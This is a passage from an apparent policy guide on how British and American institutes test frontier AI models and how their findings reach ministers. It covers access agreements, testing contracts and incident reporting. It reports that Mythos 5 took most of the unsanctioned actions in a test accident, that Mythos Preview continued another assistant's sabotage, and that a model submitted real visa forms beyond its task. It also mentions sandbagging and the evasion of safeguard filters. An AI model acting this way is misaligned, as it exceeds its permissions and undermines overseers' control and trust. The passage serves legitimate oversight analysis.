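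Outsiders later challenged the Mythos finding. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) took up the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. AISI's results support this point, because GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but it does little to justify inaction, since two such models pose a greater risk to an ordinary company than one.

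The team then writes a judgement, and the safety lead is accountable for it. A good judgement states separately how likely something is and how good the evidence is. For Mythos Preview it might read: "The model could probably take over a small, badly defended company network if someone gave it access. We have high confidence in this for simulated networks and moderate confidence for real ones. We have not tested it against a well-defended network." AISI's published conclusion was close to this, though without formal confidence levels. Readers often misunderstand judgements that use words such as "could", which one reader takes as a remote possibility and another as a prediction.

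### The briefing

The Strategy Lead or a colleague turns the judgement into a briefing. The AI Security Institute asked candidates for that post to write a ministerial briefing of at most two pages on an AI issue. It encouraged them to use AI, then asked about their prompts. A two-page briefing has to leave something out, and the easiest thing to cut is the list of conditions under which the test result holds.

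One official could report the 3-in-10 result by writing that AI can now take over company networks without human help. A more sceptical colleague could write that the model failed seven times out of ten against a network that nobody was defending. Neither sentence contains a false number, but a minister would draw opposite conclusions from them. A fair version might read: "Once inside a small simulated network with no defenders, the model took full control in 3 of 10 attempts. It would probably do better with more computing power. We don't know how it would do against a well-defended company." Journalists had the same choice, and Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site Digit, stressed that the question was still open.

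The ministers' open letter shows how a test result can change as it passes from evaluators to ministers. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), then technology secretary and security minister, wrote that AISI had found "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months". The estimate that AISI published in May covered only hacking tasks, and found that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months. Doubling every 4 months means an eightfold increase in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months means less than sixfold. Ministers may have seen a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, which had beaten the earlier trend. But a business leader could have read their sentence to mean that AI was getting twice as good at everything every 4 months.

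A week later, Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, said that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws "in testing". AISI's published evaluation contains no such result. Jarvis did not say who had done the testing, but soon afterwards mentioned that AISI had tested the model, so listeners could easily have attributed the finding to AISI. A safety lead can ask to check the technical claims in a minister's speech, but can't control what the minister says.

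### Reports and restricted briefings

Most findings reach government without a public document. Before December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Restricted briefings let officials discuss an unreleased model, or a dangerous biological technique, without helping anyone misuse it. They also make it hard for outsiders to check whether ministers got an accurate account. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, refused to tell Parliament which companies had provided models before release, because the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing.

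AISI published the first public overview of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems, and evaluators usually ran each task 10 times per model. By then models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. Their success rate in tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. Models could also deliberately underperform when told to, although AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

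One result in the report would be particularly easy to misstate in a briefing, because it compares odds rather than probabilities. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the matching figure for the AI group would be 54 per cent, which is 2.7 times as high. The 95 per cent range around the 4.7 was also wide, from 2.8 to 7.9.

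The report is useful to a safety lead as a public baseline that ministers, companies and foreign governments can quote. It is less useful for deciding about a particular model, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to show general trends rather than compare developers. It also went out of date quickly. The report put the doubling time for hacking tasks at roughly eight months, but within two months AISI's internal estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI's factsheet promised that the report would inform policy decisions, but gave no example of one.

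More regular reporting should help stop findings going out of date. AISI's *AI Risk Analysis Lead* advert says the lead will design a Quarterly AI Risk Product, which will track emerging risks, how likely they are and how much damage they could do. The lead will also manage up to three analysts and work with the wider intelligence assessment community. The post requires developed vetting, a high level of security clearance, so the product will probably draw on secret material. No issue appears in the list of publications that AISI had put online by late October 2026, so if the institute has started producing it, only people inside government have seen it.

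A small team will find likelihood hard to estimate. Evaluators can measure whether a model helps a novice, but not how many criminals want to try. An analyst therefore has to combine the test result with intelligence about real groups, and a minister should be able to see which parts of the estimate came from the test and which from the intelligence.

### What the government did about Mythos

Kendall and Jarvis asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, to get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and to sign up for NCSC warnings. The government already recommended these precautions against ordinary hackers. The advice was sensible because AISI had found that the model could beat weak defences, and nobody yet knew how it would do against strong ones.

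On 22 April Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience and asked AI companies to help build national defences. The UK Government said the money would be spent over three years through existing schemes, and invited businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge. On 15 May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to plan for the new models. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their view that AI hacking was "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". This is a stronger claim than AISI had made from its tests on undefended networks.

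The clearest example involves Ofcom, the communications regulator. Black wrote on Ofcom's behalf to operators of essential services, told them to follow NCSC advice on AI, and promised to check on their progress. The letter links to AISI's Mythos evaluation and the ministers' letter, so an outsider can trace the finding from the test to ministers and then to the regulator's demand.

There is no similar public evidence linking the £90 million to AISI's tests of Mythos. Ministers might well have found the money anyway, since more than 500 organisations had already been consulted on a National Cyber Action Plan and the number of nationally significant attacks had more than doubled in 2025. Even the open letter may owe as much to Anthropic's own announcement, which came six days before AISI published its results. The advice ministers received would settle some of this, but it is not public. AISI's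 published results also don't show whether its testing changed how Anthropic released the model.

Parliament has had difficulty questioning AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's Director in September that the committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away.

### The questions that followed

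A decision usually leaves the safety lead with a new question. One was whether Britain could keep relying on developers to hand over models voluntarily. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Another was how models would perform against a network with active defences, and AISI began building ranges to test this.

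The most urgent question was how soon criminals would have the same abilities. Anthropic can refuse to serve a hacker, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In July AISI reported that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, so a company that waited until its next annual security review to act on the ministers' letter could easily have been too late.

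## Working with AI developers and paid suppliers

AISI could test Claude Mythos Preview before release because Anthropic allowed it to. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a later model, Mythos 5.1, that the institute had not seen. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI could not legally demand access. A safety lead has far more say over a paid supplier, because the government can decide what a test must cover and withhold payment if the work is poor.

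### What an access agreement settles

An access agreement sets out how a developer will let a government body test its models. Neither AISI nor the American centre appears to have published one in full, but official statements and past tests show most of what such an agreement needs to cover.

The developer should give the exact version of the model and list any later changes, so that the safety lead can decide which tests to repeat. Developers may keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before launch, so evaluators can end up with an accurate report on a version that nobody will use. AISI's April and May results for Mythos Preview, for example, came from different versions with the same name.

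The agreement also has to say how long before launch evaluators get access. They can run automated hacking tasks within days, but an uplift study takes longer because they have to recruit novices and watch them work. If access always begins a week before launch, the government will mostly learn about the risks that are quickest to measure.

Evaluators usually need the model both with and without its safeguards. They use the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, which matters if someone later steals it or gets around its refusals, and the version with safeguards to measure what an ordinary user could get out of it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

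Removing safeguards makes testing more dangerous, as AISI's July 2026 accident showed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not "explicitly told" its agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. An agreement should specify who must contain the model, who can stop a test, and how quickly the institute and the developer must tell each other about an accident.

Confidentiality has to protect both sides. A developer wants to keep its methods and unreleased products secret, while a government may not want to reveal which questions about weapons it asked. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings. Unless some of its staff had security clearance, a company could be told that its model had failed a classified test but not be told enough to fix the fault.

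Developers have a good reason to see results early, since they are the ones who can fix the model, but they also have an interest in softening the wording. A reasonable rule would give developers a few days to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but no right to approve the conclusions. It should leave the safety lead free to warn ministers at any time.

The two sides may still disagree, as they did over the July accident. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 was more aggressive than the other models they compared, and that it accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Both also found that newer models behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training might be part of the reason, but AISI could not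 rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Publishing separately let readers see this disagreement, which a joint statement would probably have made less clear.

If a developer thinks a flaw is minor and wants to release the model over the safety lead's objections, a voluntary agreement gives the lead no way to stop the release. The lead can warn ministers, publish the finding or advise departments not to buy the product.

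### British and American terms in 2026

By May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It had signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the testing.

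President Trump added a second route in June 2026 with the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A developer can ask whether its model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration completed the framework by its August deadline.

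One weakness is that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model could be very valuable to a company.

Britain has no arrangement as formal, and the AI Security Institute relies on its relationships with developers. It says that, besides borrowing their models, it gets "privileged access to their development approaches" and supports their decisions on safety. This can improve its tests, because an evaluator who knows how a safeguard works can look for its weak points. The American order is clearer about timing and confidentiality, but the British arrangement seems to give evaluators a closer view of how companies work.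 The EU's AI Office can compel a developer to hand over a model, but neither the British nor the American government can.

Another weakness in the British arrangement became clear in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said this was because the developers were American companies and the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models. Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request for Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to a set of US organisations.

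The American position had some logic, because a government has reason to repair its own systems before more people gain access to a model that can find unknown flaws in software. But the people at AISI were not ordinary users, and excluding them meant losing a second team that might have found something the Americans had missed. The hold also went ahead even though the institutes had signed a partnership in April 2024 that included sharing access to models.

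About a month later the White House changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when that summary appeared. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said AISI would keep its pre-release access. Britain regained its access without gaining any new right to it, so it could lose access again. A British safety lead should therefore build relationships with officials in Washington as well as with the companies.

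The word "voluntary" can also mislead. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer legally free to refuse a government test may not feel free to do so if it needs official goodwill to reach its customers.

International promises have not filled the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but it commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate". A signatory could still decide that testing a particular model was not appropriate.

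### Tests that led developers to change something

The best public examples come from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found in their products.

Testers at the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined these with a way of misleading the agent could have taken over the computer it was working on and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI put the attack's success rate at about 50 per cent and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The centre had early access to the agent but found the flaws by attacking the released version, so the case shows the value of government testing but not of testing before release.

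AISI spent several months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unusually deep access, including to prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that did not refuse harmful requests. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said it responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests.

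Anthropic said that it had restructured a safeguard after British testers found a general method of disguising harmful exchanges from its filters. Blocking that particular disguise would have been quick, but somebody could have invented a similar one, so the restructured safeguard is meant to deal with the whole class of attack.

All three accounts are plausible, and each company admitted to a weakness it could have kept quiet. But outsiders must rely on the companies' own accounts of how fast the repairs were and how well they worked. The companies did not give success rates for the same attacks after the fixes, which would have been the most useful evidence. Developers also choose which cases to publicize, so the lack of a well-known refusal to fix a serious flaw may mean that refusals are rare, or just that nobody announces them.

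The institutes also have a stake in these stories, because they need to show that their work is useful. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST mentions "driving voluntary product improvements" as a purpose of the American agreements but gives no example.

It is harder to show that a test improved a model's behaviour than that it closed a security hole. Anthropic and AISI, for example, did not agree on why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The July accident had a clearer effect on AISI itself. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI cut internet access in its capture-the-flag evaluations and that METR, an independent evaluation group, would carry out a review.

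### Grants, bounties and shared software

A government that pays for outside work has to decide how much of it to specify. Grants suit alignment research, where nobody knows which approach will work, because researchers can propose the question and change direction as they learn more. If a minister needs a test done by a certain date, a contract is more suitable because it lets officials set the task and the deadline.

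AISI's largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams. That averages about £450,000 per team, enough to pay a few researchers for a couple of years but less than one per cent of the cost of training a leading model. The programme is therefore best suited to theory and to experiments on small or existing models. AI developers back the programme alongside the government. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, and Anthropic is also a backer.

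AISI has also made smaller grants for research on how society can cope with AI. It offered up to £200,000 per project in October 2024 and named 20 winners in April 2025.

In November 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task. A bounty can attract a specialist who would never apply for a government job, such as a virologist with a good idea for a test. But people competing for a prize may choose tests that are quick to build, and someone who sells a test to the government still knows what is in it. AISI is probably better off writing its own tests for the most sensitive subjects.

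The institute also offers its testing framework, Inspect, which has been open source since spring 2024. A test written in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a method of scoring the answers, which can use a second model as the marker. Inspect also handles long conversations and tool use. In November 2024, AISI added a public collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

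Inspect, the free testing software that AISI funds, helps a safety lead who buys tests from suppliers. If suppliers deliver their tests in Inspect, government staff can rerun them, read the records and change suppliers without starting again. However, a published test can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer from memory. AISI therefore has reason to share the framework widely while keeping some of its tasks private.

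The EU's AI Office has bought more of its expertise from outside suppliers. In 2025 it invited bids for six lots of technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million in total. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to test agents. This is a sensible way for a new office to get help in fields where it could not quickly hire enough specialists. It still needs staff who can tell when a supplier is wrong, because the office itself would have to defend any decision it based on the supplier's work.

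### Writing a testing contract

Suppose a health ministry hires a security firm to find out whether a new model could help criminals attack hospitals. If the contract specifies only "an evaluation of cyber capabilities", the firm could run its usual hacking puzzles and report that the model solved 62 per cent, without answering the ministry's question.

The contract should begin with a threat model. It might specify a criminal with little training and a stolen password, a hospital network with ordinary defences, and success defined as locking staff out of patient records. The firm could then explain how each task relates to this attack, and the ministry would notice if no task involved getting past an alarm.

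Next, the contract should state how much effort the firm must put into elicitation, which means improving the instructions, tools and scaffold until the model performs as well as the firm can make it. A firm on a fixed fee has an incentive to stop early. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for a model released six months later, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A firm that stopped after two hours would have reported that the second model's safeguards held. The contract should therefore set minimum expert hours and computing budgets, and the firm should report how much of each it used.

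Some of the tasks should be new to the model, so that it cannot answer them from memory. The ministry should own these tasks and forbid the firm from publishing or reusing them for other clients. This matters most if the firm also works for developers, who could raise their models' scores by training on the tasks.

The firm should hand over full logs of every attempt, including failures. A table of results would not reveal a broken tool or the kind of cheating that AISI found in its own tests. NIST has also published research on this problem. With the logs, the ministry can also get a second opinion without paying to repeat the whole test. The logs may contain dangerous instructions, so the contract needs rules for storing them.

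Another team should be able to repeat the test, so the firm would have to record the model version, instructions, settings, tools and number of attempts. Because a model's results vary between attempts, the second team should expect a similar but not identical success rate. The ministry could pay to have perhaps a tenth of the tasks repeated before accepting the report. It would also need the developer to keep the tested version available, which is a reason to negotiate the access agreement and the testing contract together.

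Strict contract terms cost money and may put off small firms, and a cheap exploratory study does not need all of them. But if a minister may have to defend a decision in public, the ministry should pay for logs and repeat tests. It should also ask bidders which developers they have worked for in the past few years, because a testing firm that hopes to win its next contract from Anthropic may hesitate to write a damning report on Claude.

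### When the tested company is also a partner

Government has a similar conflict when it does business with a company it tests. The British government has become a partner of three of the developers whose models AISI most needs to judge. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. In July it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both the use of OpenAI's technology in public services and the sharing of technical information with AISI. In December AISI announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

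Even slight pressure from colleagues and suppliers can weaken safety advice, without anyone acting corruptly or giving an improper order. For example, a minister might plan to announce a new Claude service on a Monday, and AISI might find a way around the model's safeguards on the Friday before. Officials who had worked on the service for a year would want to hear that the flaw was minor. The safety lead might also worry that Anthropic would be slower to share its next model if the announcement went badly. The advice could then change from "do not launch yet" to "monitor after launch".

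Developers' money in the Alignment Project creates a less obvious risk. A researcher with a grant might avoid proposing a project that would embarrass a company that helps to fund the programme, even if they are unlikely to change a proof to please OpenAI. Outsiders would find this very difficult to detect, because there would be no record of the projects that researchers chose not to propose.

The arrangement also has a reasonable defence. Very few companies make the most capable models, and a government that refused to buy from any company it had tested would be left with weaker or untested products. As a customer, a government can also make a purchase conditional on further tests and fixes, which gives it influence it would lack as only a tester. Alignment research is short of funds, and it seems fair that companies that may profit from the technology should help pay to make it safe.

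AISI's record gives some support to this defence, because the partnership evidently did not stop it from criticising Anthropic. After the 2025 agreement, AISI published several results awkward for the company, including that Mythos Preview would continue another assistant's sabotage and what Mythos 5 did in the July accident. These publications can't show whether AISI toned down or withheld other findings.

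Some safeguards would cost little. The government should publish its agreements with developers, including any payments in either direction, and separate the staff who negotiate them from those who write test reports. Evaluators should give rival models the same tests and computing budgets, so that partners get no hidden advantage. The safety lead should be able to send findings to ministers without approval from the officials buying the product. Independent reviewers should choose which projects receive grants, and donors should have no vote.

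A more demanding safeguard is to use an assessor that takes no money from developers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the companies whose models they would assess. The federation concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but these centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. A centre that relies on the defence department for its income may be reluctant to contradict the NSA, so this safeguard would protect the assessment from developers' influence better than from the government's.

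American developers have recently agreed to a weaker form of outside checking. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had each promised the White House that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits. More importantly, the companies will choose the auditors themselves. A safety lead could still use such an audit, but should ask for the auditor's contract and full logs before relying on its conclusions.

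## Reporting lines and independence in the United Kingdom and the United States

A safety lead can face pressure from the government that employs them as well as from developers. The government can cut the budget, hold back a report or appoint somebody else, and it may be tempted to if a test result embarrasses a minister. How easily it can do so depends partly on the reporting line, the chain of officials and ministers above the post. In 2026 the British and American testing bodies both moved closer to the head of government, the British one through a formal reorganisation and the American one through an informal request to its staff.

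### What a reporting line decides

A testing body inside a ministry usually shares that ministry's budget. If a science department has to save £20 million, its minister can cut funding for AI testing or for university laboratories, and the universities probably have more support in Parliament. A body with its own line in the national budget is harder to cut quietly.

The reporting line also determines how quickly a warning can reach someone who can act on it. An official four levels below a minister has to persuade three people in between that a finding is urgent. Reporting directly to a prime minister avoids that step, but a prime minister may have ten minutes for a subject that a junior minister would spend an afternoon on.

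The safety lead's superiors often have a say in what the body publishes. They rarely need to forbid a report, because delaying it can have the same effect. Developers replace their models every few months, so an assessment that waits half a year for approval may describe a model that few people still use.

A safety lead whose boss can dismiss them overnight may soften a warning without being asked to. By convention, British ministers do not hire and fire civil servants themselves, although they can make it known that they have lost confidence in one. Many senior American officials serve only as long as the president or a department head wants them.

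An organisation chart does not always show who has these powers. If the president's staff give a director daily instructions, they are in charge, even when the director formally reports to a standards agency.

### AISI moves to the Prime Minister's office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology the same month. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office on 22 July, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government placed AISI in that office.

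The AI Taskforce is in the same office. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance as the taskforce's chair. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the COVID-19 pandemic and later a science minister. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce because they thought it had shown what a unit clearly accountable to the prime minister could achieve.

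The AI Taskforce's lines of accountability are less clear. Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, who as Cabinet Secretary is Britain's most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan attends Cabinet and also "will lead" the Taskforce. It is based with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Oliver Ilott became the senior official in charge of it in August.

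The government did not say in either announcement which of these people AISI's Director reports to, or whether the institute sits under the Taskforce or beside it. This matters because the Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and also leads on spreading the use of AI across the public sector. For example, AISI might find that a model chosen to draft tax letters can be tricked into revealing other people's records. If the Director reports to Ilott, the first senior official to hear about the flaw is also responsible for getting such systems into use. If the Director reports to Romeo or Burnham, the warning can reach them without going through the Taskforce.

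This conflict existed before the move. Ilott's official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, lists both "AI opportunities" and AISI among his responsibilities at the old science department. Narayan's position also combines the two aims. The government published his October speech on AI security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), on behalf of both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

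Ministers could already steer the institute when it was further from Downing Street. In a statement published by UK Parliament, the government turned AISI towards security and crime and announced partnerships with defence scientists and the national security community, as well as a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. It did not need a new law for any of this. A later minister could narrow the institute's remit further in the same way, wherever it sits in government.

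### Jade Leung's two jobs

For about a year, AISI had a more direct route to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. On 15 August 2025, the government appointed Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Leung held both jobs and divided the week between Downing Street and AISI. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), Leung would report to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary.

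The arrangement let someone who understood the tests explain the results directly to the prime minister, rather than through several officials who might not understand them. But it also meant that a person who helped to produce the evidence was advising on how to respond to it. The adviser's job included unlocking the benefits of AI and supporting economic growth, so a bad test result could have given Leung conflicting duties. There is no public sign that this happened.

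The arrangement was also potentially awkward for AISI's Director, because a colleague, Leung, had direct access to the prime minister that the Director's post did not provide. If the two had disagreed about a finding, the prime minister might have heard only Leung's view.

The double post ended in September 2026. Leung still connects the two bodies as AISI's Vice-Chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, but now combines these newer roles with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office promised to appoint a new AI adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course", but does not appear to have named one by early December. Burnham's July reorganisation provided for an adviser to support the Taskforce, so the vacancy leaves a gap in the plan. It is also unclear whether the next adviser will work at AISI too or hear about its results from others.

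### Three directors

AISI has had three directors since 2023. The first, Ilott, had been a deputy principal private secretary in Downing Street and had run the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID taskforce. He was promoted in August 2025 and remained responsible for the institute in his more senior post. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced him that autumn as interim director. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, within weeks of the move to the Cabinet Office.

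This turnover is fairly high for a body that depends on long relationships with developers, and Beaumont was only ever interim director. A temporary director may have less authority to refuse a minister's request, but Beaumont had a career at GCHQ to return to, which may have made it easier to give unwelcome advice.

Nothing public suggests that ministers removed either man because of a finding. But AISI was not very open about the first handover. It confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after he had started and Transformer, an AI policy publication, had asked about it. The public has a reasonable interest in knowing who is responsible for judging the most powerful AI systems.

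### The American centre's difficult year

The leadership of the American centre, now called CAISSI, was much less stable. Collin Burns became its director in April 2026 and left within days. Chris Fall, the next director, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of the centre's parent agency, NIST, then took charge as acting director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November, reports that Burns was fired. CAISSI does not appear to have had a permanent director since then.

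Raman heads both the centre and its agency, NIST, which shortens the reporting line and leaves no separate agency head for the centre's head to disagree with. But Raman also has the rest of NIST to run, and a developer negotiating over an unreleased model, or an evaluator who wants to contest the wording of a report, needs someone with time to deal with the problem.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, although most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, a company the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer can benefit from having a credible tester vouch for its products.

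The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It still publishes guidance for the whole industry. In October it issued guidance on AI incidents with two other agencies, and its draft guide to uplift studies remains open for comment. Unlike this guidance, a report on a named model can embarrass a particular company.

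The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so a lack of material probably doesn't explain why it has published so little. There could still be an innocent explanation, since a small centre that keeps losing its directors may struggle to finish reports, and some results may be too sensitive to publish. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre is finding few serious problems or finding many and not disclosing them.

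Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is weaker evidence than a published order would be, but it is consistent with an earlier report, relayed by Reuters in October, that three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House.

If the account is right, the informality is itself a problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Raman would still answer to Congress for the centre's work, though someone else might be making the decisions. If a report were never released, Lutnick could truthfully tell Congress that his department had not stopped it. The new reporting line might also make records harder to get, because NIST is subject to freedom-of-information requests and some White House offices are not. The British government, by contrast, announced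 its reorganisation, though it left important details vague.

### The Super Intelligence Force

CAISSI's staff were drawing closer to the White House as President Trump created a new body there to coordinate AI policy. He announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, the week after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

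Each of the force's four leaders already has another senior job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson leads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and Scott Kupor leads the federal personnel office. Emil Michael is the under secretary of war for research and engineering. None of them runs a body whose main purpose is to test AI models.

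The force has no legal authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it can't fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. But its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can sue a company that misleads its customers, and Michael's department buys AI systems and has its own AI office. A developer would therefore be unwise to treat a request from the four of them as optional.

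On 15 October the force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. This began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The leaders agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cyber-attacks and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The last of these should cover at least part of the alignment problem. According to a White House account, the force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

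Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took charge of a working group on the safety accord that AI chief executives signed in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will check whether companies comply. That task would suit CAISSI if the centre had the staff.

### Who receives an incident report

The force's most concrete project is a system for reporting AI incidents. Shortly after the force was created, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving a model it was testing. The model was supposed to complete a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications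 across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

The force responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm quickly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They put Michael in charge of designing a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

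A day after the first meeting, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published voluntary advice on the same subject. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten practices, from building technical controls to sharing information publicly. For example, a developer should verify and strengthen an agent's containment before restarting it after misbehavior. The developer should also coordinate with affected parties and notify the government.

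The agencies' guidance defines a "control incident" more narrowly than the range of problems Michael's system is meant to cover. An agent must take significant action that nobody told it to take, and the action must compromise the operator's controls, security measures or rules, including implicit ones. The visa applications would probably qualify, since nobody had told the model to use the live website. A criminal tricking a model into writing malware does not qualify, because the model is following a hostile person's instructions. Michael's system will need to collect both kinds of case and keep them separate, since the first may point to an alignment problem and the second to a weak safeguard.

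On 12 November the task force considered standards for developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) reported that at the end of November, with over a third of the 120 days gone, the force was still weighing how developers and infrastructure companies should share information. Some developers were meanwhile building their own disclosure systems, which could leave the government with reports that are hard to compare.

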